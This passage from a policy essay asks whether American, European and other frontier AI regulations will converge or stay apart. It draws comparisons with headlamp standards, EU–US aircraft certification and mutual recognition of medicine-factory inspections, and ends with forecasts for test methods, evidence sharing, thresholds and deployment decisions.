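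Illinois's law follows the same template but adds a yearly outside audit from 2028. An earlier version of California's bill would also have required audits, from 2030, but the legislature removed them, CalMatters reported. If Congress had made California's final law a national ceiling in late 2025, Illinois could not have added its audit requirement. Illinois therefore benefited from the lack of a national rule, even though its governor, JB Pritzker, wanted one. Before signing the law, he said that Congress ought to be passing similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported.

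A good reply to these arguments is that governments can join some parts of their rules and leave others separate. They could use a common form for incident reports, record test settings in the same way, and let regulators share what they learn, all without lowering anyone's standard for releasing a model. These changes would make separate rules work better, because officials could see whether a stricter state was catching problems that the others missed.

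Waiting also has drawbacks. Companies build their procedures around the first laws that apply to them, so weak rules can become hard to change even without a formal agreement. Most American states have no frontier AI law, so their residents depend on what California, New York and Illinois require.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal agency that can set and enforce standards for companies. That power would help with outdated tests if the agency used it. The three-year limit in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have forced Congress to revisit the ceiling, but three years is a long time when a test can become useless in months. A federal floor that an agency updates would avoid most of the risk of settling on the weakest rule. But it would not give companies the single national rule they want, and it may need their support to pass.

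## How far the headlamp case carries over to AI

The headlamp history gives some idea of which parts of their AI rules governments are likely to merge, but a single case can't give a probability. Even if 95 out of 100 pairs of national safety rules eventually merged, headlamps could easily be one of the five pairs that didn't. People also choose headlamps as an example because the rules stayed apart. They would have little reason to cite the rules on concealed-headlamp covers, which matched almost word for word.

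Even as a single case, headlamps can show how regulators who agreed on most of the engineering kept two different rules for decades, and whether the same could happen with AI.

### Why countries miss a rule that would help them both

Separate rules often start by accident. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, point out that when a technical problem has several workable solutions, people working separately often develop different standards, even if they share the same science. When a fire destroyed much of Baltimore early in the twentieth century, crews came from as far away as New York, but most could only watch because their hoses did not fit the local hydrants.

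How hard it is to fix a mismatch depends on the kind of problem. In *International "Standards" and International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal distinguish coordination problems, where everyone gains from matching and nobody gains by breaking away afterwards, from prisoners' dilemmas. In a prisoners' dilemma, everyone is better off if all keep to a rule, but each can do even better by breaking it. Low beams are mostly a coordination problem, since a country that had adopted a common beam would have had little reason to break away.

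Somebody still has to pay to change, though. In *Setting International Standards*, Mattli and Büthe (2011) call standards one of the most important non-tariff barriers to trade and ask who wins and who loses when countries set international ones.

Suppose a common headlamp rule would save two imaginary countries, North and South, 6 each over the life of the rule, because manufacturers could make one lamp for both. A country that changes its rule pays 8 for new tools, spare parts and research.

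| | South keeps its rule | South adopts North's rule |
|---|---|---|
| North keeps its rule | North 0, South 0 | North 6, South −2 |
| North adopts South's rule | North −2, South 6 | North −8, South −8 |

Each country would like the other to change. But each does better by keeping its own rule, whatever the other does, so both stay where they are. This wastes money, because if South changed, the two countries together would gain 6 + 6 − 8 = 4. If B is each country's saving and C is the cost of changing, the countries get stuck in this way whenever:

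C/2 < B < C

North could pay South 3 to change, which would leave North with 3 and South with 1. Governments rarely pay each other to rewrite lighting rules, but a concession elsewhere in a trade deal has the same effect. North could also threaten a tariff that would cost South 3 unless it changes, and South would accept a loss of 2 to avoid the tariff.

Timing also matters, because if both countries have to replace their rules anyway, South will spend most of the 8 whatever it does. If choosing North's rule adds only 2 to South's costs, South gains 4 by matching, and the two countries disagree only about whose rule to use. The country with more bargaining strength tends to get its way, although both may hold out for years, each hoping the other gives in.

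A small importing country with no lamp factories might change its rules alone because the change would cost it so little. Canada and Australia both incorporated UN rules without waiting for the United States.

Finally, the countries could keep their own rules and accept each other's lamps. Nobody would have to retool, but each country would accept an unknown loss of safety, r, for a net gain of 6 − r. This option is the closest to what happened with headlamps. The common beam that NHTSA refused in 2009 was optional, so switching costs cannot explain the refusal. NHTSA did not know r, and its procedure put the burden of proof on the petitioners. Existing investment made a compulsory common rule expensive, and uncertainty about safety blocked the cheaper, optional one.

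### Comparing headlamps with frontier AI

| Factor | Headlamps | Frontier AI | Which way it points for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of making two versions | New hardware and tooling | Usually the same model, with extra tests and paperwork | Weak pressure for a common rule |
| Investment in existing rules | Decades of tools, spare parts and case law | Most of the laws are very new | Convergence |
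| Number of producers | Many carmakers and suppliers | A few leading developers, mainly American and Chinese | Convergence, except between the US and China |
| Speed of change | A rule could last for decades | A test can become useless in months | Either way |
| Harm across borders | Glare stays on the road | Hacking and copied models cross borders | More need for a common rule, but harder to keep |
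| Who certifies | The maker in the US, a government under UN rules | Mostly the developer | Convergence |
| Agreement on measurement | A shared unit, with different limits | No shared unit | Apart, for now |
| Secrecy and rivalry | Very little | Secret tests and export controls | Apart |

It would be a mistake to count the rows, because some matter much more than others.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examines when one market's law changes a product everywhere. If a law requires a change early in development, such as in how a company trains a model, making two versions means doing expensive work twice, so the company is more likely to sell the stricter version worldwide. If the law only requires a disclaimer at the start of a chat, the company can easily add it in Europe alone. Most evaluation duties fit neither case because testing a model does not change it. A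 developer can send the same results to every government, and the main burdens are staff time and delay.

Developers can also skip a market for a while. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research group GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of them in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, mostly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for these models.

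A developer that can skip Europe has less reason to lobby for a common rule. But skipping Europe has become rarer, and no company did so with a publicly released model in the first five months of 2026. Developers seem to prefer a single worldwide release when possible.

*Speed.* North and South found it easier to match their rules when both had to replace them anyway. AI regulators will often get that chance, which headlamp regulators got about once a generation. But the headlamp experts took eight years to draft a common beam, and an AI test that took that long would be worthless. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls testing before release a moving target for this reason. Fast change therefore favours guidance that institutes can revise every few months over treaties with fixed tests.

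An AI model can do harm far from the country that allowed it, whereas a badly aimed headlamp dazzles only people nearby. After the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its model in January 2025, 13 jurisdictions investigated it, and Italy banned the app within 72 hours. The think tank CEPS (2026) notes that anyone could still download the model's weights even after the ban.

When a model released in one country can harm another, coordination can become a prisoners' dilemma. Suppose North and South each have a company that could release a risky model. Each release is worth 5 to the company's own country but causes expected harm of 4 in each country. If only North releases, it gains 1 and South loses 4. Each country gains 1 by releasing its own model, whatever the other does, but if both release, each ends up with 5 − 4 − 4 = −3. Both would be better off if neither released. A common rule on release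 would therefore need someone to check that each country kept to it. The headlamp case provides no evidence on whether governments can manage that.

Self-certification and type approval were hard to combine for headlamps, but this is much less of a problem for AI. Developers do most of the testing under both the European and American rules, and although the EU asks for a report before a model goes on sale, it does not have to approve the model first.

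American and European laboratories could agree that a headlamp measured 300 candela, but AI evaluators have no comparable shared measure. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what outcome a drug trial should measure or what makes an aircraft airworthy. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that without standard methods, other people struggle to verify or reproduce the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. It also describes the difficulty of translating broad legal duties into claims that an auditor can check. These measurement problems keep national rules different today, but they may be the easiest obstacle to reduce, because governments can improve measurement without accepting more risk.

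*Secrecy and rivalry.* Headlamp regulators published their limits, their research and their reasons for refusing petitions. When the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it published neither the order nor its reasons. According to Just Security, Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic also said these weaknesses were minor and common to other models. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now be a bigger barrier to Europe's access than European regulation.

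### The case that AI rules will stay apart

The best reason to expect lasting separation is that some governments may not want a common rule. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) calls the present situation "strategic fragmentation", in which countries insist on their own rules to serve national goals, even if this makes AI systems harder to use across borders. It also points to competing certification schemes with no agreements to recognise each other's results. In the North and South table, a government that sees control over AI as an advantage over its rivals might put its saving from a common rule at zero or less. No payment for switching costs would then be enough to persuade it to adopt one.

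Governments can also use safety tests to protect their own companies. Büthe and Mattli describe a 1986 Japanese standard that the country's young ski industry had requested and no foreign ski met. The official reason was that Japanese snow was different, which was easy to recognize as a weak argument. If a government used a secret AI test to keep out a foreign model, outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether the government was being cautious or protecting its own companies.

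American industry has also been less keen on international standards than European industry. In 2001 and 2002, Büthe and Mattli surveyed people who worked on standards at American and European manufacturing companies. At least 87 per cent of each group expected more standards to come from international bodies. The vast majority of Europeans welcomed this, but Americans were almost evenly split. Büthe and Mattli explain the difference by how well each side's domestic institutions fit the international ones. The survey is old and did not cover AI, but American standards policy now aims to dominate international standards, which suggests that the attitude persists.

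This argument works well for decisions about which models people may use, but much less well for testing methods. A government that wants to control AI still needs to know what a model can do, and a better test helps it regardless of who else uses it. The existing frontier laws also overlap a great deal, so they are less "incompatible" than *Aiming for AI Interoperability* implies AI regulation is in general.

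### The case that they will converge

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the opposite case. It argues that government institutes will find out where a common approach would help as they test models. Developers will also push for a common approach, because they won't want to give each institute a different kind of access, answer the same questions repeatedly or wait through several rounds of tests that produce the same evidence. If the institutes agree on the best steps for a test and then build them into their national rules, those steps become a standard. The paper compares this to the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

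The AI rules are also new, so governments have little to discard. And because there are few frontier developers, they could make a common method normal practice before any law requires it.

This argument is weakest at the step from expert agreement to regulation. Experts agreed on a common headlamp beam, but regulators never put it into their rules. In crash testing, too, American and European experts helped to develop a "world" side-impact dummy, introduced in 2004, but Büthe and Mattli reported in 2010 that US and European regulators still used different dummy standards. Like these experts, most of the AI institutes cannot write rules, although the EU's AI Office both tests models and enforces the law.

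The nuclear comparison is also too generous, because IAEA inspectors can count and weigh nuclear material. Even so, the AI institutes belong to governments, an advantage the headlamp experts lacked in 2004. In that respect they are more like the committee that agreed on the American cutoff in the 1990s, whose members included NHTSA.

### Aircraft: trust that the other side can withdraw

Both arguments need testing against cases other than headlamps. Aircraft are a useful test case because American and European rules still differ, but each side relies heavily on the other's approvals. The current agreement dates from 30 June 2008, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration, FAA (2018). It entered into force on 1 May 2011.

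The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) page *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement* describes three ways to treat an American approval. In the simplest cases, the approval is valid in Europe as it stands. In others, EASA issues its own approval without any technical review. Where the risks are greater, EASA makes a work plan and decides how closely to look. It also publishes a list of significant differences between the American and European standards. An official can therefore accept some foreign approvals without repeating the work and still check others.

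The FAA and EASA had been extending this trust. AviTrader's *FAA and EASA update aviation safety agreement* (2017) describes a revision to their agreement that let each accept more of the other's approvals without technical involvement. Then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, and EASA grounded the type on 12 March 2019.

EASA examined the aircraft itself rather than simply waiting for the FAA to approve the repairs. According to EASA (2020), about 20 of its experts worked on the aircraft for about 20 months, or more than 30 years of work if they did it full time. EASA required the same changes to the aircraft as the FAA but differed on two points of operation. It explicitly allowed pilots to stop a false warning that shakes the control column, and it temporarily barred the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. The National reports that EASA's head, Patrick Ky,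 told the European Parliament that the agency had stopped reducing its involvement in American projects and would make more of its own safety assessments.

EASA could withdraw its trust because it still had people who could do the work. An AI regulator that relied on foreign evaluations and let its own testers go could not do the same.

Trust seems to have partly recovered. In March 2026 EASA added a document on validating low-risk products, and Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that leaders of the two agencies will regularly review how they certify newer kinds of aircraft. But in June both agencies were still reviewing documents and aligning their criteria for the 737 MAX 7 and MAX 10, according to Aviación al Día (2026).

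Politics can disturb even this system. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Threatens Canada With More Tariffs Over Jet Snag* (2026) reports that in January President Trump threatened to decertify Canadian aircraft and impose a 50 per cent tariff on them unless Canada approved several Gulfstream jets. Bloomberg Law's *Bombardier Sees Gulfstream Nod in Canada Soon After Trump Threat* (2026) reports that two weeks later the head of Bombardier, the Canadian jet maker, expected Canada to approve them soon. The jets may be safe, but an approval given under such a threat gives other regulators weaker evidence of safety than one given without it.

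### Medicine factories: about nineteen years from agreement to recognition

The United States and the EU first agreed to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories in 1998. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had three years to decide whether the systems in 15 EU countries were equivalent to its own. GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the FDA had about 30 criteria but had not worked out how to apply them. The agency expected to spend about $10 million, mostly on some 125 staff-years. The two sides never fully implemented the arrangement, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

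The second attempt went much better. In 2012 Congress let the FDA recognise foreign inspectors who could meet American requirements. Abdoo (2019) reports in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* that, from 2014, FDA experts watched EU officials audit the inspectorates of all 28 member states. The FDA also required each country to promise to keep company secrets and to have proper safeguards against conflicts of interest. It recognised the first countries in November 2017 and the last in July 2019.

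Under the new agreement, published on EUR-Lex, the EU assesses "equivalence" while the United States assesses "capability", which helps to explain the agreement's success. The FDA had to establish that foreign inspectors could do the job, which is easier than showing that two sets of rules save the same number of lives. NHTSA's procedure for headlamps required something closer to the latter. The two sides' rules could also stay slightly different. FDA officials had already said in 1999 that the two sides did not need identical definitions of good manufacturing practice, and each kept its own.

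This recognition is useful but narrow. It covers factory inspections, and each side still decides which medicines people may buy. FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* limits it to routine inspections and leaves out human vaccines for now. Malta's inspectors are recognised for some human medicines but not for sterile ones. Either side may still inspect a factory itself. Recognition for veterinary medicines was not complete until May 2026, three years after it began.

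By December 2019, the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU because it could use European findings instead. This saved work, but it does not show whether medicines became safer. Abdoo reports that a committee of the US National Academies found surprisingly little data on how well such agreements between regulators work.

Like headlamps, aircraft and medicines are not a random sample, because they are cases where cooperation succeeded. They show that governments can rely on each other's technical work while keeping different rules. But that took years, and the governments kept the right to check that work.

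### What to expect from each part of the AI rules

These three histories suggest that the parts of AI regulation will develop differently. The table gives an expectation for each part through 2029 and an outcome that would prove it wrong.

| Part of the rules | Expectation | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Most institutes in the international network record and report tests in broadly the same way | In 2029, most of them still leave out settings that others need to repeat their tests |
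| Acceptance of evidence | The US and the EU use each other's results informally, with no duty to accept them | Either one formally accepts the other's evaluation in place of one its own law requires |
| Legal thresholds | The US and the EU set no common pass mark for a dangerous ability | Both write the same pass mark into binding rules |
| Deployment decisions | The US and the EU each decide for themselves whether to block a model | Either one accepts a binding duty to follow the other's decision |

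Test methods are the part most likely to converge. The institutes already share a guide that draws on an American draft, and none of them has decades' worth of equipment to replace. A country can also adopt a common way to record settings without giving up control over what happens to the model. Secrecy is the main threat to convergence, since institutes may stop publishing the details of their most important tests.

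The medicines agreement gives a rough timetable for the acceptance of evidence. The FDA took three and a half years to get from the first audits it observed to its first recognitions, and about five years to finish. It already had the necessary legal power when it started. If American and European officials began similar work on AI evaluators in January 2027, the same pace would bring the first recognition in mid-2030. They might go faster, because there are far fewer AI institutes than medicine inspectorates. But the FDA could watch inspectors apply an established practice, while AI evaluators are still working out theirs.

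A compute threshold only determines which models a law covers, and it is easy to copy. South Korea chose the same figure as the American states, and the United States and the EU could easily end up with the same one. A pass mark is much more like the headlamp glare limit, because it sets how much danger a country will accept and which companies may sell their models. Better measurement would help governments compare their pass marks, but they could still disagree about where to set them, as headlamp regulators did even though they had a good unit of measurement.

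National deployment decisions are the least likely to merge. EASA kept the power to ground an American aircraft despite years of close cooperation, and in frontier AI, military rivalry and secret evidence make merging harder still. Unfortunately, a common rule could do the most good here, because a model released in one country can harm people in another. After a serious accident, several governments might block the same model within days, which would be consistent with this expectation if each had decided for itself. A treaty that obliged them to act together would prove it wrong, and a bad enough accident might persuade them to sign one much faster than any of these precedents suggests.
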